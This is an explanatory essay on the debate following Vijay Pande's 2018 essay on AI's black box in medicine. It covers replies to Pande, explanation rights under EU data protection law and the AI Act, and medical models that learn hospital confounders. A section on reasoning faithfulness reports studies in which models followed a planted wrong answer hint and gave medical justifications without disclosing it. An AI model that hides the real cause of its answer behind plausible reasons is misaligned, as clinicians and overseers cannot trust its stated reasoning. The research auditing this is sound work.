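# Responses to Vijay Pande's essay on AI's "black box" and the dispute over interpretability and performance

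## Pande's argument and the reply that doctors can give reasons

Machine-learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, the system adjusts its internal weights, often millions of them, until its answers fit the examples. The result can be a very good classifier whose workings nobody can understand. Engineers call a system a *black box* when people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the steps between, because they are too complex or the owner keeps them secret. This is awkward in medicine, where a doctor or patient has to decide whether to act on the output.

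Someone who wants to understand the decisions can replace the black box with an *interpretable model*, which is constrained so that people can follow its actual calculation. A short list of rules is one example. Or they can keep the black box and add a *post hoc explanation*, in which a separate method accounts for an output afterwards. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a particular prediction. A post hoc explanation may not match what the model computed.

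Vijay Pande founded the distributed-computing project Folding@home at Stanford, and by January 2018 he was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he invested in medical AI. That month, his New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's 'Black Box' Is Nothing to Fear* (Pande, 2018) answered two warnings, one in a 2017 MIT Technology Review article, "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", and one in a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University. According to the article, nobody really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do. Pande reports that the institute recommended that public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education avoid such technology.

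### The argument in four steps

Pande's firm republished the essay as *Why We Shouldn't Fear AI in Healthcare* (2020). Its reasoning comes down to this:

1. Human judgment is itself a black box.
2. An AI diagnosis has "a direct connection to the data", where a doctor relies on intuition and a limited number of patients.
3. People can audit and question an AI system in ways they cannot question a brain, and better tools are coming.
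4. So the black box is the wrong thing to worry about, though AI still needs oversight.

Pande's first step is to imagine a patient asking a doctor how she reached a diagnosis. The doctor could name some of the data, but she could not say which studies, mentors and half-remembered cases had shaped her view, or how they combined, and she could not rule out influences she was unaware of. Pande compares her to a divorced couple who cite infidelity, even though another couple in the same position stayed together and the divorced couple themselves cannot fully say why their marriage ended.

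The second step is the weakest. A model can be directly connected to its data and still rely on the wrong part of it, as when it learns to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. The third step relies partly on future technology. Developers could already audit and refine models in 2018, but Pande also counts debugging tools that "will inevitably be built" and brain-computer interfaces. In a 2023 podcast episode, according to a16z's description, he and the Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli discussed how the black box "could someday become a 'clear box.'"

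Pande writes that AI "can — and should — be interrogated and interpreted", so he is not quite a defender of opacity. He also never claims that making a model understandable reduces its accuracy, which is the usual defence of black boxes. He expects that doctors will come to manage AI systems much as pilots manage an autopilot, and that people will need AI to understand AI.

Teachers of law and ethics have listed Pande's essay in at least three open casebooks, including one for a Fall 2020 course on the ethics and governance of AI.

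### Berjon: reasons that a colleague can check

Few writers on these questions answered Pande by name, but the web technologist Robin Berjon did so within months. In *Fear the Black Box*, Berjon finds two hidden assumptions in Pande's essay and rejects both: that AI is opaque in the same way that a mind is, and that opacity alone settles whether to trust a decision.

Berjon argues that a doctor explains a diagnosis by laying out her reasoning in meaningful steps that a third party could reproduce. If she is wrong, a colleague can point to the step where she went wrong. This has nothing to do with retracing which neurons fired, a record that would be gibberish even if someone could obtain it. Much of machine learning offers only the software counterpart of that record. The difference matters most when a conclusion is surprising. Colleagues can ask a doctor for arguments that would persuade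 them of an unexpected diagnosis, but an unexpected output from a machine may be a flash of genius or a bug, and it can be hard to tell which. Berjon also appeals to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he reads as giving people a right to an explanation.

He does not want to ban black boxes, and thinks some may be worth their risk. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, once clinical trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective. Berjon proposes that developers put algorithms that affect people's lives through equally thorough trials. He adds that if brains and programs are interchangeable as decision makers, the same safeguards should apply to both.

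Pande and Berjon are partly addressing different questions, since Pande asks whether the doctor's stated reasons caused her diagnosis and Berjon asks whether they support it. A doctor who acted on a hunch and built the argument afterwards fails Pande's test, but her colleagues can still check the argument against the patient's chart. That check is very useful but limited, because a sound argument supports this diagnosis but is little evidence of whether the intuition behind it, which will also produce her next diagnosis, is reliable.

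### Is it a double standard?

Philosophers took up the same comparison without citing Pande. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators hold machines to a standard no human meets. Their critic Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts the reasoning into premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision maker.
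2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

Support for premise 1 comes from psychology and law. Prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then search the precedents for something to justify it. People can handle only three or four relationships at a time and give too much weight to recent events, and the reasons they give afterwards can hide all of this even from themselves. One explanation for why people demand reasons more strongly from machines, from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues (summarised in Young 2022), is that people wrongly think they understand how other humans decide.

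Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to explanation for AI decisions. They want explanations at the level people use with one another, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. For example, someone might explain that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had overspent and is saving for a house, and a catalogue of her brain states would not improve on that. An equivalent explanation of an algorithm's decision would state which factors counted and how much, or what would have changed the result. A car insurer using an algorithm could tell a customer that she would have had the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving were at night. Zerilli and colleagues think the amount of transparency required should depend on the stakes, whether a person or an algorithm is deciding.

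They allow that a stricter standard for AI would probably be fair if AI could be far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They set aside a related ground for strictness, that AI might be capable of more transparency than humans, because to their knowledge nobody in the literature on explainable AI had argued this. Pande had argued it in The New York Times that January, but they were not wrong, since an op-ed is not part of that literature. The third step of Pande's argument is still awkward for him, because it gives a reason to hold AI to a higher standard than doctors.

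Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, draw that conclusion, again without reference to Pande. They argue that if designers can easily make an algorithm more transparent than a person, they have a default reason to do so. Designers often can, because an algorithm's architecture is easier to inspect and change than a brain's. Designers are also more responsible for the algorithms they design than for how other people think. The default reason can be outweighed, for instance when a strict transparency rule would keep a powerful but opaque system from making a breakthrough.

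Günther and Kasirzadeh back this with two cases. In the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, a faulty sensor fed a wrong angle to the stability system of a Boeing 737 Max 8. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That is no help to anyone trying to prevent the next crash, for which investigators need the design detail that the system leaned heavily on one sensor. The other case is an image classifier that decides whether a picture contains a dog. Somewhere inside, it may combine pixel values into a quantity such as

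$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

and no belief about dogs corresponds to that. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a *proper* black box. A post hoc method could put an approximation of the quantity into words, but nobody could verify that the words were faithful to it, a difficulty they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

The Boeing case is the stronger of the two, but it involves conventional engineering. It shows why investigators need design details, without showing that they could learn anything from those of a deep network. Günther and Kasirzadeh still resort to design-level explanation for proper black boxes, and that kind of explanation is close to what Berjon dismissed as a list of neurons firing.

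Hill accepts premise 1 but disputes premise 2. He thinks how much of a decision maker is hidden matters less than what the hidden part is liable to do. Human opacity is stable, similar from person to person and comparatively safe, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human hunch would lead to. His everyday example is discrimination, where the fear is that AI will find new ways of being racist and new ways to hide it. Plausible reasons produced after the fact would make matters worse by disguising the process.

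Hill offers no measurements, and "uniform" overstates how consistent doctors are, since they can reach different decisions about the same patient from the same information. But the objection depends only on a difference of degree between doctors and AI, and it holds without the paper clip example. Even a radiologist with a bad hunch is still looking at the lungs. If premise 2 is false, the first step of Pande's argument can be true without being reassuring.

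Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests comparing AI with specialists. Patients cannot follow an oncologist's reasoning without something like her training, and they act reasonably in deferring to her. Ross treats transparency mostly as evidence of trustworthiness, and other evidence might serve instead. This supports Berjon's case for trials more than Pande's argument, because the oncologist's colleagues can follow her reasoning even if her patients can't, while nobody is in that position with a black box.

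### Machines that give reasons

Pande and Berjon were arguing about systems that returned a label or a score. Large language models can also give an argument for their answer. In *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (April 2025), the Oxford bioethicist Hazem Zohny separates *mechanistic transparency*, insight into a system's architecture, training and internal processing, from *reasoning transparency*, the ability to set out in ordinary language the steps and justifications behind an output. His example is AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. AMIE has little mechanistic transparency, but he thinks it has in some ways more reasoning transparency than human clinicians, since it lays out its reasoning every time and ties it to published guidelines.

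AMIE's legibility comes from its design. One part of the system chats with the patient. Another retrieves clinical guidelines, drafts four care plans and merges them, and the software forces its output into a fixed order of patient analysis, objectives, then a plan with citations. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each with three visits and an actor as the patient. Specialists who did not know the source judged AMIE's treatments to be in line with guidelines in 89% to 93% of cases, depending on the visit, against 75% to 81% for the physicians. AMIE's treatment plans were also more precise; a precise plan names a drug and a dose, for example, rather than just "an antibiotic".

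Two of Zohny's other figures need correcting. He writes that reviewers would have preferred AMIE's plan for themselves or their family in 42% of cases and the doctor's in 8%, but nobody asked the reviewers which plan they would prefer. Those figures are median win rates that Palepu and colleagues calculated from separate quality ratings by specialists and patient actors, with a median tie rate of 50%. Zohny also credits "thinking out loud" with cutting hallucinations from over 5% to 0.7%, but those are leaderboard scores for two successive Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

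His caveat that AMIE had been tested only on simulated patients is now out of date. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it, but never needed to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. Blinded evaluators rated its diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as the physicians', though the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The study is a step towards the trial Berjon asked for, but it had no control group, and the physicians received AMIE's transcript and list before they saw the patient, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent.

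### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

Zohny's other caveat is that some of AMIE's deliberation could be justification produced afterwards. He cites research by Anthropic suggesting that models that write out their reasoning may still rely on cues they don't mention. If so, AMIE would resemble the doctor in Pande's essay, who can give reasons for a diagnosis but may not be able to explain fully how she reached it.

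Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three leading commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. In one experiment they asked for an answer and up to five reasoning steps, then blacked out the material behind one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. On its own, this is weak evidence, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer. Removals also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

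Their other main experiment is harder to explain away. They added a line to the question in which they labeled a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

Accuracy was between 86% and 92% without the hint, so the hint caused most of the wrong answers. Two of the three models gave medical reasons for those answers without mentioning the hint. Disclosing the hint did not make Claude more resistant to it.

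Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, instead changed clinical facts in the questions, such as turning "acute" into "chronic" or swapping a patient's sex. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. In 72.9% of the edits, neither happened. One model, asked about *chronic* mountain sickness, kept reasoning about the acute kind. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not itself an error. The fault is that the reasoning leaves out the changed fact. Most of the 14 models were small or old, and the three commercial ones did not expose their reasoning text, so the figure should not be applied to the strongest systems.

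Asking the model again, or asking a second model, does not solve this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 medical exam questions, found that consistent answers and agreement between models can hide after-the-fact reasoning. A second model that merely agrees on the answer has not examined the steps of the argument, which is how Berjon's colleagues were supposed to catch a bad one.

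All of these experiments are audits of the sort Pande said AI would allow. A researcher can give a model the same case with one word changed and no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a doctor. Xu and colleagues generated about 364,000 answers this way. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), such experiments are the only way to find out why a model gave an answer, because a checklist can be used to verify only what the model stated. A clinician reading a single output has no such experiment available. She can apply Berjon's test by checking whether the guideline AMIE cites supports the plan, but she can't tell from the text whether the guideline influenced the recommendation.

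## What EU data protection law requires by way of explanation

How much explanation a machine's decision requires is also a legal question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018, four months after Pande's essay, which does not mention it. Legal scholars had been arguing since 2016 about whether the regulation gives people a right to an explanation, as Berjon believes it does. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, did not answer that question until February 2025, and then only in part.

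### What the regulation contains

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

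The GDPR is stricter about automated decisions in medicine. Health data belong to its special categories, and Article 22(4) forbids solely automated decisions based on them unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A hospital that wanted software to choose treatments on its own would normally need each patient's explicit consent, even if the hospital could explain how the software worked.

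Articles 13 and 14 list what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for similar information later. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

Recital 71, which is part of the GDPR's preamble, includes in its list of safeguards the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no obligation by itself. The binding articles have only the vaguer phrase about logic.

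### Does the right exist?

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman did much to popularise the idea that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), they told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. They may have been right about the effect, but the paper is short, and they devote more of it to discrimination and why models are hard to explain than to how a recital could create a legal duty.

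Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017) that the GDPR guarantees only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why it reached a particular decision. A bank would have to tell applicants that its model uses income and debts, for example, but not why it turned one of them down.

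Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi make two main arguments. The first is that the European Parliament proposed including an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in the recital. The second is that an organisation gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system. The second argument holds for those two articles but not for Article 15, because people can request access after the decision. They respond that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. That is fair as to the consequences, but it doesn't show that the "logic involved" must also be general.

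In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argue that "meaningful" information must mean something to the person who receives it, who is probably not an engineer, and must at least let her exercise her other rights. One is the right to contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it. They also doubt that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a full account of the model plus the applicant's data already explains her result. This reading makes the articles most consistent with one another, though it leaves open how much information is enough.

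In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale focus more on whether a right to an explanation would help than on whether it exists. In the subtitle, they call it "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They point out that the legal conditions are narrow and that the explanations computer scientists can produce may not be the kind lawmakers had in mind. They also warn of a "transparency fallacy", since people who have just been refused a loan rarely have the time or expertise to audit a lender, even with an explanation. They would rather put duties on developers in advance, through impact assessments and certification. Berjon's proposal of clinical trials for algorithms shares the advantage of not relying on the patient to find the fault.

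### Explaining a decision without opening the model

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell then proposed a kind of explanation that organisations could give regardless of what the law required. It tells people what would have had to be different to change the decision. The car insurance example from Zerilli and colleagues is one such explanation.

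To find one, a program takes the person's data $x$ and looks for altered data $x'$ that produce the desired output $y'$ with as little change as possible. For a model $f$, it minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the desired one, and the program increases its weight, $\lambda$, until the difference is small enough. The second term, $d$, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The search needs only the model's outputs or gradients, and the person who receives the answer never sees the model.

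A hypothetical lender computes a score by subtracting an applicant's debt from half her income, both in thousands, and approves loans at 10 or above. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 8, so the lender refuses her.

| Counterfactual | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Less debt | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| More income | 44 | 12 | 10 |
| Some of each | 42 | 11 | 10 |

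The refusal has several true explanations, and the lender has to choose among them. Measured in thousands, the debt explanation is closest, because it changes debt by 2, while the income explanation changes income by 4. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell prefer to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 10 and debts by 4, the income change counts as 0.4 and the debt change as 0.5, so income becomes the explanation even though the applicant and the model are the same.

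The lender can check a counterfactual by running the altered application and confirming that the answer flips. This is an advantage over methods like LIME, which approximate the model. But a counterfactual can leave out other factors that affect the decision, which matters more. Suppose the lender also gives 5 extra points to applicants from a favoured district, and this applicant lives elsewhere. Everything in the table is still true, and she could pay off her debt without ever learning about the district.

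Counterfactual explanations also work better for loan decisions than for medical scans. A borrower can understand a change in her debt, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and the smallest change that flips its answer may alter scattered pixels in a way no radiologist would notice.

### When a doctor makes the final decision

Pande expected doctors to stay in charge of AI systems. If a doctor considers an AI's output and then decides for herself, the decision is not based *solely* on automated processing, so Article 22 does not apply. The duty to explain the system's logic probably doesn't apply either, although the articles that impose it require that information "at least" for Article 22 decisions, so it could arguably cover others.

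Cloisters note in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" has long been a concern because it might let an organisation escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. EU data protection authorities tried to close that loophole in guidelines they revised in February 2018, days after Pande's essay. Under the guidelines, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

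The Court's first ruling on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, went further. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then turned down. It argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the test. Otherwise the lender would owe an explanation it couldn't give, while the agency, which knows how the score was produced, would owe none. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, in practice, the credit agency has to comply with Article 22, and not just the lender.

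The case was about credit, but the reasoning could apply to a clinic. If a hospital denied a treatment to nearly everyone below a cut-off on a vendor's risk score, the score would closely resemble SCHUFA's. A radiologist who regularly overrules the software does not rely on it in the same way. The Court had evidence that a low score almost always led to a refusal, and it did not say how much less reliance would still count as strong. A hospital could therefore come under Article 22 with software it already uses, if its doctors came to trust the software and stopped disagreeing with it.

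### The Court's answer

The case that dealt with explanations began when an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it sent her also showed *very good* credit standing, contradicting the assessment the operator had acted on.

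An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but CK could not get the ruling enforced. The dispute then reached a Vienna court, which had to decide what the agency had to give her. An expert there thought she needed the data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges that corresponded to each value, plus a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the agency's answer.

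In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the decision-making mechanism works and its result. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so "meaningful information" has to include those reasons. It used Recital 71 to support this reading but based the right on Article 15, which is binding. The ruling goes against the main conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, though the Court agreed with them that organisations need not publish their algorithms.

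The Court also ruled that an explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies the law. The person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision and, according to the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the organisation used them. For a credit profile, it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, so the company cannot answer a request by saying that nobody understands its black-box neural network.

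The Court also held that an organisation claiming a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person gets to see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

It is less clear how anyone would catch a false explanation. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which partly answers Rudin's complaint that the law does not require explanations to be faithful. But the Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify what the agency told her, and the CJEU did not give her a general right to the means of doing so. It held only that the agency must explain the mismatch between the two results. CK knew something was wrong because the agency's account contradicted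 the refusal. If the agency had sent her a false account that fitted the refusal, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

### Amendments and the AI Act

As of early December 2026, the GDPR provisions behind these judgments are unchanged, but the EU is negotiating amendments. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop that change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states announced a common position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the position on personal data, AI training and cookies but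 does not mention Article 22. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, expected in February 2027.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, uses the disputed words in the heading of one provision. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) applies when someone makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously affects a person. The decision doesn't have to be based solely on that output, so the right still applies when a human makes the decision. The person is entitled to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This explanation need not cover how the model arrived at its output, so an organisation could probably provide it without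 knowing that.

Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, does not change Article 86 but postpones the main rules on high-risk systems, including the ones that define them, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Systems on the market before then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except for those that public authorities use, which must comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, Article 86 is therefore in force but will bind almost nobody until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* that the postponement also covers the duty to tell people that such a system is involved. People are unlikely to ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about.

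Even then, the right will not cover the case Pande wrote about. Article 86 applies only to the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and, in health care, emergency triage and eligibility for public services. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and medical devices fall under Annex I. So a patient ranked by triage software in an emergency department will be able to ask the hospital for an explanation under Article 86, but a patient whose doctor relies on software to read a scan generally will not. The second patient can still use the GDPR to ask for a copy of the output, since the Court treats data an organisation generates about someone as that person's data, but she has no clear right to know how the software arrived at it.

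## How medical models learn the hospital instead of the disease

Pande wrote that an AI diagnosis has a direct connection to the data. But medical data also reflect who treated the patients, where, and with what equipment, and a model can predict well from that information alone.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project compared models by *AUC*, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that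 gives each feature a weight. The researchers rejected the network anyway, because a separate rule-based system, which they could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients.

The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if a hospital used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would withhold the treatment that made the rule true. Using the model this way would cause *dataset shift*, a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

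The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. They were more worried about harmful patterns they didn't know about. Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It adds up risk scores for individual features and a few pairs of features. People can view each score as a graph, which an expert can redraw or delete. The model's AUC of 0.857 was the best of the five methods they compared. It found the asthma pattern again and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, perhaps because they too get earlier or more aggressive care. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the old network had probably learned similar patterns for chest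 pain and heart disease, but that nobody knew at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

### Recognising the hospital

A model that reads medical images can pick up signs of how a patient was cared for, even if nobody entered that information as data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana images for *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

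The network's AUC on the Indiana images was in line with its results on the Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) and the NIH images alone (0.733). It reached the unusually high 0.931 only when the test mixed images from those two systems, so the lower Indiana result does not show that the network got worse at reading lungs at a new hospital.

The likely explanation is that the network was partly recognising the hospital. The hospital is a *confounder*, a variable linked to both the input and the outcome, and a model can use it in place of signs of disease. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from each of these two systems and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

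To see how far the hospital alone can take a model, suppose that it ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and never looks at a lung. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images, a share of $a = 0.915$, and 27,881 of the 138,648 negative ones, a share of $b = 0.201$. Now draw one positive and one negative image at random. The model ranks them correctly if the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, which has probability $a(1-b)$, or about 73%. If both come from the same system, which happens about 25% of the time, they tie, and a tie counts as half. So

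$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2} = 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues ran such a model on their test set, which held a fifth of the patients, and got 0.861.

Some of the gap in pneumonia rates came from how the hospitals worked. Most of the Mount Sinai images were taken with portable scanners, for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

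Zech and colleagues then varied only the pneumonia rate within each hospital system. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, kept the overall rate at 5%, and trained a network on each set. The "hospital alone" column below shows the result of applying the formula above to their rates.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC at training hospitals | Network's AUC at Indiana |
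|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the network performed equally well on the internal test and in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on the internal test. This improvement is the strongest evidence in the paper, because no other difference between the hospitals can explain it. The drop in performance in Indiana is less certain, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide.

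### Two models for hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for confounders within one hospital system. They trained and tested models on 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, and the models predicted all 20 variables studied better than chance. The models identified the scanner almost perfectly and predicted with some success (AUC 0.79) whether the X-ray had been ordered as a priority. They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given no image, only hospital-process variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, detected fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

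To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose about as many without fractures from similar patients. If both groups have the same mix of ages and scanners, a model can't use age or scanner to tell them apart.

| Variables matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits, including pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
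| Patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than chance, so the model had been detecting fractures almost entirely through other variables. Researchers who matched only on age and sex would have missed this.

The same test gave a very different result for a model that Gale and colleagues had built from emergency department X-rays in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Badgeley and colleagues suggest several reasons. Gale's system used one network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, which removed the edges where scanner markings tend to be. A second network then analyzed the joint at 1024 × 1024 pixels, whereas the Mount Sinai model used the whole X-ray shrunk to 299 × 299. Gale's team had also partly checked their labels by hand and had about twice as many training images, with a fracture rate of 12% rather than 3%.

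The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the test could have missed an unrecorded confounder. But to account for most of an AUC of 0.99, the confounder would have to separate broken hips from intact ones almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. The Mount Sinai model was kept simple so that the researchers could compare many models quickly, and its failure is therefore poor evidence about deep learning in general. Both systems were black boxes, but Pande's premise seems to have been true of only one of them, and the difference lay in the data and the engineering.

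A hidden confounder can also mislead a doctor who supervises the model, as Pande hoped doctors would. If the model has already used the patient's age and the doctor then adjusts for age, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.86 of a model that learned from both together.

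### Finding the fault by inspection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses Zech's study as a warning about black boxes. She writes that the network was picking up on the word "portable" in the X-rays, and that the team would have noticed the problem if it had used an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model".

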